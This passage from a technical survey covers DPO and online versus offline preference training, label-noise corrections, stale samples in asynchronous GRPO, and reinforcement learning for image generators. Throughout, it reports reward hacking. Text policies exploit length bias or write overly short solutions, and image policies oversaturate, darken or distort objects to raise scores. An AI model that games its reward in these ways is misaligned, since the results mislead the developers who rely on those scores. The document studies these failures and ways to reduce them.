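π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

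r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every output to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss that depends only on the policy and the reference model:

Loss = −log σ(m), where m = β log(π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))

Here y₁ is the preferred output, y₂ is the rejected one, and m is the margin. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one, the margin is 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626.

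The strength of each update is proportional to σ(−m), so DPO updates most on pairs where the policy disagrees with the label. This helps when the labels are right. But if the policy correctly favours one output by a margin of 2, a correct label gets a weight of 0.12 and a reversed label gets 0.88, about seven times as much.

Any scorer can be used to choose the pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues used an answer key to pair a random correct output with a random wrong one, skipping prompts whose outputs were all correct or all wrong. When they used a reward model instead, they paired the highest-scoring output with the lowest-scoring one.

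Checkers and reward models pass on errors differently. Suppose two of eight outputs are correct. If the checker also accepts a wrong one, a third of the possible pairs consist of two wrong outputs. If it instead rejects one of the correct outputs, a seventh of the pairs consist of two correct ones. The checker ranks a wrong output above a correct one only if it makes both mistakes in the same group or the answer key is wrong. A reward model can do so with one large mistake, because choosing the highest score also favours the output it overrates most.

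### Labelled maths and judged instructions

Lanchantin and colleagues varied both the source of the reward and the age of the samples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on maths problems with an answer key and, separately, on requests people had sent to ChatGPT, where Athene, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored the responses. Every *s* updates, they copied the trained parameters to the model that wrote the samples. Training is online when *s* = 1, semi-online when *s* is larger, and offline when they never copy the parameters, which leaves the original model to write every sample.

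The table gives accuracy on three sets of maths problems.

| Training on maths | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Offline DPO was clearly worse than the other trained policies, which performed about equally well. Training on samples up to 100 updates old did not measurably hurt performance. The reported standard errors on MATH-500 are 1.1 to 1.6 points and reflect variation between repeated samples from a finished policy, not between training runs.

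For instructions, two language models, an older GPT-4 and GPT-4o, graded the policies on AlpacaEval, which adjusts for length, and ArenaHard.

| Training on instructions | AlpacaEval (GPT-4) | ArenaHard (GPT-4) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4o) | ArenaHard (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
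| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved 44% to 56% of online DPO's gain in maths and 24% to 46% in instruction-following, so fresh samples may matter more with a reward model. The experiment can't establish this, because the two tasks differed in other ways. The instruction runs used only 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 steps of 32 prompts, so offline DPO could reuse the same stored outputs almost 50 times, while online DPO got new ones on each pass. The tasks also had different values of β, output limits and optimiser settings. With the instruction settings, training at *s* = 100 was too unstable to use.

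Both rewards encouraged shortcuts. The reward model gave longer replies higher scores, and the policies' replies grew longer during online and semi-online training, so the researchers used a length-adjusted reward to choose checkpoints. In maths, the original model's shorter solutions were more often correct. Although the maths reward was based on an exact check of the answer, some online runs picked up this misleading correlation and learned to write extremely short solutions, which lowered accuracy. This happened when the reference model stayed fixed, so the team updated it along with the model that wrote the samples.

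### Mixing the two rewards

The same team used online DPO to train policies on both kinds of task. DPO makes this easy because it trains on pairs that show only which output is better, so a pass/fail verdict and a reward model's score don't need a common scale. GPT-4o graded the last two columns.

| Starting model | Trained on | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
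| Llama | Nothing | 47.4% | 23.7% | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Llama | Maths | 58.7% | 32.9% | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Llama | Instructions | 35.0% | 15.0% | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Llama | Both at once | 57.3% | 31.7% | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| Instruction-trained | Maths | 54.7% | 30.4% | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Maths-trained | Instructions | 33.3% | 13.2% | 78.8 | 61.2 |

Training with the reward model alone lowered the MATH-500 score by 12 points. Training on maths afterwards recovered the loss, and mixing the tasks avoided it. When maths came first, the instruction training that followed erased all of the policy's gains in maths. A developer who uses a reward model last therefore has reason to keep some labelled problems in the mixture.

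The effect on instruction-following is harder to explain. Maths training raised the instruction-trained policy's AlpacaEval score from 62.8 to 71.9 without any new instructions. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest this is because the benchmarks contain some maths and code questions. The score of 78.8 in the last row may have a simpler cause, since that run used 100,000 instruction prompts instead of 1,000.

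### Where label errors go

The labelling errors in a fixed dataset don't change during training. If 500 of 10,000 pairs have the wrong output marked as better, the policy trains on those same 500 in every pass. In on-policy learning, the judge labels new outputs as the policy produces them, so random errors tend to cancel out, but systematic errors can spread to outputs on which nobody has tested the judge.

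In the instruction results above, fresh samples helped a great deal even though the reward model was biased towards length. Those results don't support the idea that stored samples are safer with a flawed judge, but the runs were fairly short and only language models graded them.

Work on DPO itself poses a stronger challenge. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used fixed preference data to train Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tried DPO and two related losses, each with seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

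The policies still over-optimised, even though no judge scored new outputs during this training. As they moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell, following the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning. With a weak KL constraint, most runs reached their highest win rate within the first quarter of the data. The largest model was less prone to this than the smallest.

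This happens because the loss compares only the two outputs in each pair. Suppose the preferred output's probability falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one's from 10% to 1%. The loss falls because the preferred output has gained relative to the rejected one. But the total probability of all other outputs, none of which are labelled, has risen from 80% to 94%.

Conflicting labels make this worse. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, in which the first is labelled once as better than the second and once as worse. The loss is lowest when the policy gives each of those two answers a probability of 50%, but also when it always gives the third, which nobody has rated. In a small simulated task, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

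A fixed dataset limits the number of wrong labels, but it doesn't stop the policy from producing outputs unlike those in the dataset. An on-policy learner gets a score for any strange outputs it drifts towards, and a reasonably good judge will often mark them down, whereas an offline learner gets no score for its own outputs and so isn't corrected.

Reweighting can partly make up for training samples that the current policy didn't write. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses importance ratios to make stored pairs count as if the current policy had written them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the same idea to the judge by retraining the reward model on the original labels as the policy changes, giving more weight to outputs that the current policy is likely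 to write. This improved summarisation and chat without new labels. But reweighting can't help with outputs that are missing from the data.

Pairs sampled from the model being trained aren't always better. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) reports that Phi-2, a small model, got worse when it trained on pairs of its own outputs. This may be because a weak model's outputs can all be poor, so even the preferred one isn't worth imitating.

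Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that cautious offline training increases reward hacking later. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, then online against three reward models. Their measure of damage was 31 at the lowest β, 43 at the middle one and 146 at the highest. With only three settings, this order would occur by chance one time in six. They propose that a high β makes outputs less varied before online training starts, but the measured variety was almost the same in all three policies, so this explanation also has little support.

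### Losses for mislabelled pairs

If a known share of labels points the wrong way, a developer can correct the DPO loss much as the backward correction adjusts a verifier's rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO, where f is the share of flipped labels:

Corrected loss = ((1 − f) × loss as labelled − f × loss with the label reversed) / (1 − 2f)

Suppose f, the share of reversed labels, is 0.2 and the policy favours the better output by a margin of 1. The ordinary loss is 0.31 if the label is right and 1.31 if it is reversed. The corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. Since 80% of labels are right, the corrected losses average 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with the true label. As f approaches 0.5, the correction's denominator approaches zero, and at 0.5 the labels carry no information.

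According to the guide, most real annotation noise falls between 5% and 20%. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which would imply a flip rate of 16% if every disagreement came from independent labelling errors. Some of the disagreement surely came from differences in taste, which a flip rate doesn't describe.

In tests, a single correction for the whole dataset helps only partly. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a set of safety preferences. Plain DPO was very sensitive to the flipped labels. Robust DPO and a similar method, cDPO, deteriorated more slowly, but still noticeably at high flip rates. CompassDPO's own method performed best. It limits updates that conflict with the policy's current ranking.

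The pattern of label errors also matters. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), the noise-robust method Dr.DPO performed worse than plain DPO when 20% or more of the labels were flipped in a way that depended on length. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the assumed flip rate vary from pair to pair.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its policies beat DPO trained on unflipped labels, with win rates of 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. More errors are unlikely to improve training. The original labels probably contained mistakes too, and the method may improve DPO for reasons unrelated to flips. Only 26% to 51% of the method's corrections fell on pairs that the researchers had flipped.

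*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that repeated rounds of DPO refresh the outputs but don't remove the uncertainty in people's preferences. That is true when people really disagree or are consistently biased, but independent labelling mistakes should still average out if the policy trains on enough different pairs.

### When samples go stale

In asynchronous training, a sample becomes outdated while it is being generated and while it waits in a queue, because training continues to update the model. *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024) studied this effect with a reward model and found that results generally got worse as samples became more outdated. Online DPO was the most robust of the methods it tested, and larger policies were also more robust.

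Most later work uses maths problems with labelled answers, where training on old samples can do harm even if the scorer makes almost no mistakes. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on MATH. They varied the learning rate and how many updates passed before the new weights were copied to the model that generates the samples. The table shows how many updates each run completed before its reward collapsed. The results were the same for both models.

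| Learning rate | Copy every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates between copies, but the timing of the collapse depended only on the learning rate. The columns match exactly partly because the researchers could date a collapse only to the nearest copy. Lowering the learning rate can merely postpone the collapse, so a long period of improvement doesn't prove that a setting is safe.

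Unlike reward hacking, this failure is visible without a trusted scorer, because the reward itself falls sharply.

Lanchantin and colleagues' semi-online DPO run with *s* = 100 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ trained well, even though the product of the two is about 30 times the lowest product at which a run collapsed here. This fits the finding that DPO tolerates old samples better than other methods. The comparison is loose, however, because their optimiser settings made many updates smaller than expected from the learning rate.

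Part of GRPO's weakness may come from negative advantages. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that log probabilities have no lower limit, so repeated training on a stored bad output can lower its log probability indefinitely. A policy that trains on its own samples soon stops producing that output, so training stops lowering its probability. In DPO, the downward pressure weakens as the margin between the preferred and rejected outputs grows.

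*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces collapse to the same kind of token, one with a negative advantage that the current policy has already made unlikely. Ordinary clipping removes these tokens, as in the fourth row of the PPO table, but with old samples it also removes much of the useful signal. Widening the allowed ratio range to 0–5 restored fast early learning but also let the harmful tokens back in.

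*COPC* (2026) notes that the ratio corrects a sample's weight but not its advantage, which still depends on how the older policy would have continued the text. In GRPO, an output can get a positive advantage by beating a weak group from the older policy, even if it is no better than what the current policy usually writes.

On labelled tasks, training on old samples reduces accuracy little if the method makes suitable corrections. On Qwen3-8B with samples 16 updates old, *GAC* (2026) averaged 53.7% over seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for fresh samples, while other off-policy methods fell 4 to 5 points behind. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) matched or beat GRPO on maths and code with a method designed for old samples. Without such measures, heavy reuse of samples lowers accuracy. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) found that accuracy fell for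 GRPO and two variants as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16.

Comparing the accuracy of old and new samples can mislead, because the old ones may come from harder problems. In *DORA* (2026), fresh outputs were correct 58.9% of the time and outputs one update old 55.6%. The gap disappeared when the researchers compared problems of equal difficulty. Hard problems need longer outputs, which are more likely to be unfinished when the policy updates.

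### An experiment to separate the two effects

These results don't show whether a judge's errors do more harm with fresh samples than with old ones. The asynchronous maths experiments use labels, and Lanchantin and colleagues changed the task along with the reward. A better test would train policies on one set of problems with an answer key, using three rewards: the key, a judge that can't see the key, and the key with random errors added at the judge's measured rates. It would run each reward on samples of several ages, from online to offline, and grade every policy against the key.

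The important comparison is between the accuracy gained from fresh samples with the answer key and with the judge. Suppose fresh samples raise accuracy from 54% to 60% with the key, but only from 53% to 55% with the judge. The judge's errors then remove four of the six points gained with the key. If the policy trained with random errors gains nearly six points, the loss comes from the pattern of the judge's errors, not their number. If fresh samples help equally with all three rewards, developers can choose the reward and the sample age separately.

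All the runs should use the same algorithm and enough problems that the offline policies don't train on the same few pairs dozens of times. Like other tests of judge rewards, this one needs several runs of each combination, and they should continue well past the point where policies usually begin to exploit a judge.

Another experiment would directly separate the effect of the samples from the effect of their scores. The researchers would save every output from an online run trained with the judge, then train a new policy on the same outputs in the same order, using scores from the answer key. If the new policy does well, the judge's scores caused the damage in the first run. If it also does badly, the outputs themselves had become poor training data. A control run would use the saved outputs with the judge's original scores, because training a policy on outputs it didn't write could itself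 do harm.

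## Do the findings hold for image generators?

Nearly all the experiments so far trained models that write text or code. Image generators are a useful test of the same ideas because a program can count the giraffes in a picture, but a picture with the right number can still look terrible.

### From noise to a finished image

Most of the image generators in this research are diffusion or flow models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each step until a picture remains. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), which treats each of these steps as an action. The policy sees the prompt and the current noisy image and produces a slightly cleaner one. Only the finished image gets a score. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) gives the update direction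 as the average of

r(x₀, c) × Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

where c is the prompt, xₜ is the image with t steps to go, and x₀ is the finished image. This is the same update as for text, with denoising steps in place of tokens.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies GRPO's comparison within a group to flow models. These models normally produce the same image from the same starting noise, so the optimiser has no random choices to make more or less likely. Flow-GRPO therefore adds noise at each step and adjusts the rest of the step to keep the overall distribution of images the same. Each step then becomes a draw from a normal distribution, whose probability is easy to calculate. The method also generates training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward.

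### Three ways to score an image

When a program gives the reward, the prompt itself serves as the label. GenEval, a widely used benchmark, builds its prompts from templates, so the program knows which objects, colours, numbers and positions to look for. An object detector finds the objects, and fixed rules compare them with the prompt. For counting, Liu and colleagues used the reward

1 − |number found − number requested| / number requested

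An image with three giraffes instead of four gets a reward of 0.75. For rendered text, the reward is 1 minus the number of character edits needed per character of requested text, so a sign that reads "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" also gets 0.75.

The comparison with the label is exact, but a neural network first has to find the objects or read the text in the image, so the checker makes mistakes even when the label is perfect. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval's evaluator had rejected and judged 190 (83.7%) to be correct. That percentage covers only rejected images, and GPT-5.5 may also have misjudged some of them.

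Preference models learn from people's choices between images. PickScore and HPSv2 (the second version of the Human Preference Score) start from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger preference model from Arena, a company that ranks models by public vote. Arena started from a 27-billion-parameter model and trained it on about 5 million votes.

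Vision-language judges, which read both images and text, can answer questions about an image or apply a rubric. *RubricRL* (2025) scores criteria such as counts, legible text and realism separately for each prompt. Ban and colleagues used an average of 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt, arranged in a tree. For example, if the image contains no mandala, the software marks "Is the mandala symmetrical?" as a "no" without asking the judge. Developers also combine judges. *WeLM-Image* (2026) uses four, which cover agreement with the prompt, aesthetics, rendered text and naturalness.

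### Training with and without a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with three rewards, each with and without a KL penalty. They then measured image quality on separate prompts, using scorers not used in training. DeQA rates visual quality, and ImageReward predicts human preference. Before training, the model scored 4.07 on DeQA and 0.87 on ImageReward.

| Reward | KL penalty | Result on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
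|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | No | 63% → 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Object detector | Yes | 63% → 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text reader | No | 59% → 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text reader | Yes | 59% → 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

Without the penalty, the detector reward produced images with nearly perfect content but much worse quality. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same pattern. Policies trained with checkable rewards simplified or dropped the background, while those trained with preference rewards produced recurring styles and colours. The paper describes the damage from checkable rewards as typically more severe.

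Training on PickScore did not lower the quality scores, perhaps because PickScore resembles the scorers that measured quality. But without the penalty, different starting noise led to almost identical images. Scorers that rate one image at a time can't detect this loss of diversity. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), one policy's ImageReward score rose from 0.84 to 1.12 in the first 30 steps, while a measure of diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179. ImageReward was not used in training there either, so keeping a scorer out of training does not protect against this failure.

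The KL penalty worked better here than in the text experiments, where Gao and colleagues found it had much the same effect as stopping early. With the penalty, Liu and colleagues reached the same detector score as without it and kept the image quality, but training took longer. The penalty probably helped because many different images can reach the maximum detector reward, and it favours those closest to what the original model would have produced. Training can take much longer with the penalty. In *GARDO* (2025), a run with a KL penalty and a different algorithm had reached only 72% on GenEval after 400 steps.

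### Large advantages from tiny differences

GRPO magnifies small score differences, which matters more for images because images generated from the same prompt often look alike and preference models give them nearly equal scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the magnified differences an "illusory advantage" and blame them for much of the reward hacking in image generation. In their remedy, a judge compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is its share of wins.

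The table shows an example with two prompts and four images for each. The images for prompt A are almost indistinguishable, while those for prompt B differ clearly. The last column divides by the standard deviation of all eight scores instead of the four scores for each prompt.

| Image | Score | GRPO advantage | Share of wins | Advantage from wins | Advantage with batch-wide division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
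| A1 | 0.280 | −1.07 | 0 | −1.34 | −0.03 |
| A2 | 0.281 | −0.53 | 0.33 | −0.45 | −0.01 |
| A3 | 0.282 | 0 | 0.67 | +0.45 | 0 |
| A4 | 0.285 | +1.60 | 1 | +1.34 | +0.04 |
| B1 | 0.200 | −1.07 | 0 | −1.34 | −1.50 |
| B2 | 0.250 | −0.53 | 0.33 | −0.45 | −0.75 |
| B3 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.67 | +0.45 | 0 |
| B4 | 0.450 | +1.60 | 1 | +1.34 | +2.25 |

The gaps in group B are 50 times as large as in group A, but ordinary GRPO gives both groups the same advantages. If A4 leads by 0.003 only because its colours are slightly more saturated, training reinforces saturation as strongly as it reinforces the real improvement in B4.

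Wang and colleagues observed this kind of drift when they trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev. With HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated around step 160. With UnifiedReward as the reward, the images became unnaturally dark. Three scorers not used in training, including PickScore and ImageReward, rated the HPSv2 policy above the untrained model, although the policy's score on a test of prompt-following fell from 61.3 to 58.8. Preference models evidently favour some of the same features, much as the OpenAI judges missed some of the same flaws in the text experiments.

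On the same test, the policy trained with win rates scored 69.5, compared with 63.6 for direct training on UnifiedReward. The table shows that win rates only limit how far one unusual score can stand out, and don't make nearly tied images count for less. A control run with win rates calculated from the same UnifiedReward scores reached only 64.3, so most of the gain seems to have come from the judge that compared the pairs. The change of objective still helped somewhat, because the control run reduced the drift towards dark images.

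Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, rather than the group's, deals with near ties more directly. According to *CANDOR* (2026), Flow-GRPO's code already does this, although the formula in its paper uses the group's standard deviation. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) also finds that dividing by the group's standard deviation overstates advantages, and suggests adjusting the division or dropping prompts whose images get similar scores. None of these changes removes the scorer's bias. If a preference model gives saturated images higher scores, those images will also win when it compares images.

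### Testing the rewards against people

Comparing scorers with each other can't show which is right. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, therefore had three people label images from the public Flow-GRPO model, which Liu and colleagues had trained with the detector reward and a small KL penalty. For each of 398 new prompts, the labellers judged one image from this model and one that a vision-language model had picked from 16 candidates generated by the untrained model.

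| Who judged the images | Untrained model, best of 16 | Trained model, one image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% correct | 75.9% correct |
| Detector similar to the training reward | 59.5% | 70.4% |
| Vision-language judge similar to the picker | 77.1% | 76.6% |

The trained model led by 5.5 points according to human judgements, by almost twice that according to the detector, and not at all according to the vision-language judge. The detector accepted 89.7% of the trained model's correct images but only 78.9% of the untrained model's. The vision-language judge accepted 34.7% of the wrong images that the picker had chosen, compared with 18.8% of the trained model's wrong images. This would be expected if the picker favours wrong images that similar models mistake for correct ones. As with text, a judge's error rates depend on how the outputs were generated or selected, so error rates measured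 on random images can mislead.

The trained model's lead came from prompts that specify a position, such as one object to the left of another, where labellers put it 37 points ahead. On the other prompts, the two models were about level. The detector reward therefore led to an improvement that people could see, but the labellers judged only whether an image matched its prompt, not whether it looked good.

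In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, which generates images as a sequence of tokens, separately on four rewards: HPS, an object detector, a vision-language judge, and HPS combined with the detector. Training on a single reward raised that reward's score but lowered others. The detector and the judge each lowered the preference and quality scores, and HPS lowered the scores for correct objects. All four policies produced distorted objects, such as duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets.

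The researchers then used human labels to build 202 pairs, each with one clean image and one containing such a distortion. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. HPS preferred the clean image in 108 pairs (53%), barely more than chance. ImageReward, the best existing scorer, reached 68%, counting ties as half. A vision-language model instructed to find distortions reached 80%.

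Adding that model's score to the detector reward raised the policy's realism on the WISE benchmark from 0.41 to 0.56. Training with the detector alone had raised it from 0.36 to 0.41, while image quality, as measured by DeQA, fell. The automatic measures therefore differ on how much harm the detector reward did.

### Rewarding content and quality together

Ban and colleagues trained a stronger generator, FLUX.2-dev, with several combinations of rewards. They then used Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare the trained models' images with the original's on 1,000 prompts from real users.

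| Reward | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Arena's preference model | 50.7% |
| Checklist of requested content | 36.6% |
| Both | 58.9% |
| Both, with a penalty for unrequested additions | 64.2% |

When the preference model was the only reward, the reward kept rising while the images matched their prompts less and less. Training on the checklist alone made the images lose detail and left the policy well below its starting point. The penalty for additions worked best when it applied only to prompts that required strict adherence. Applying it to every prompt made images blander when their prompts allowed for invention, and the win rate was 60.5%.

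The team also built detectors for two exploits it had found, garbled text and a drift towards photographic realism. The policy won only 52.6% of comparisons when avoiding an exploit earned extra reward, but 63.5% when a detected exploit cancelled any positive preference reward. A bonus for avoiding a fault gives the policy another score to maximise, much as the rubric formula for text gave an empty reply credit for containing no false claims. The detectors didn't improve on the 64.2% achieved without them, but averaging the parameters of the two policies raised the win rate to 66.0%.

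In blind votes by Arena's users, the averaged policy scored 1,202, compared with 1,133 for the untrained model. Under the usual Elo formula, a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The users didn't vote on the policies trained with only one kind of reward, and each configuration ran once, so the case for combining rewards still depends mainly on the model that judged the policies.

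### What changes when the output is a picture

Judge rewards carry almost the same risks for image generators as for text models, but the case for labelled ground truth is weaker. In school maths, the designer mostly wants a correct final answer, which an exact check can verify. An image needs more than correct content. A detector can confirm that it shows four giraffes, but not that they have the right number of legs or stand in a convincing landscape. Without a KL penalty or a second reward for quality, training can degrade everything the detector doesn't check.

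Variety also matters more for image generators than for maths models. A maths policy can give the same correct answer every time with little loss, but someone who asks an image generator for four pictures usually wants four different ones. Rewarding variety requires a score for the whole group of images, which detectors and preference models don't provide when they rate each image separately.
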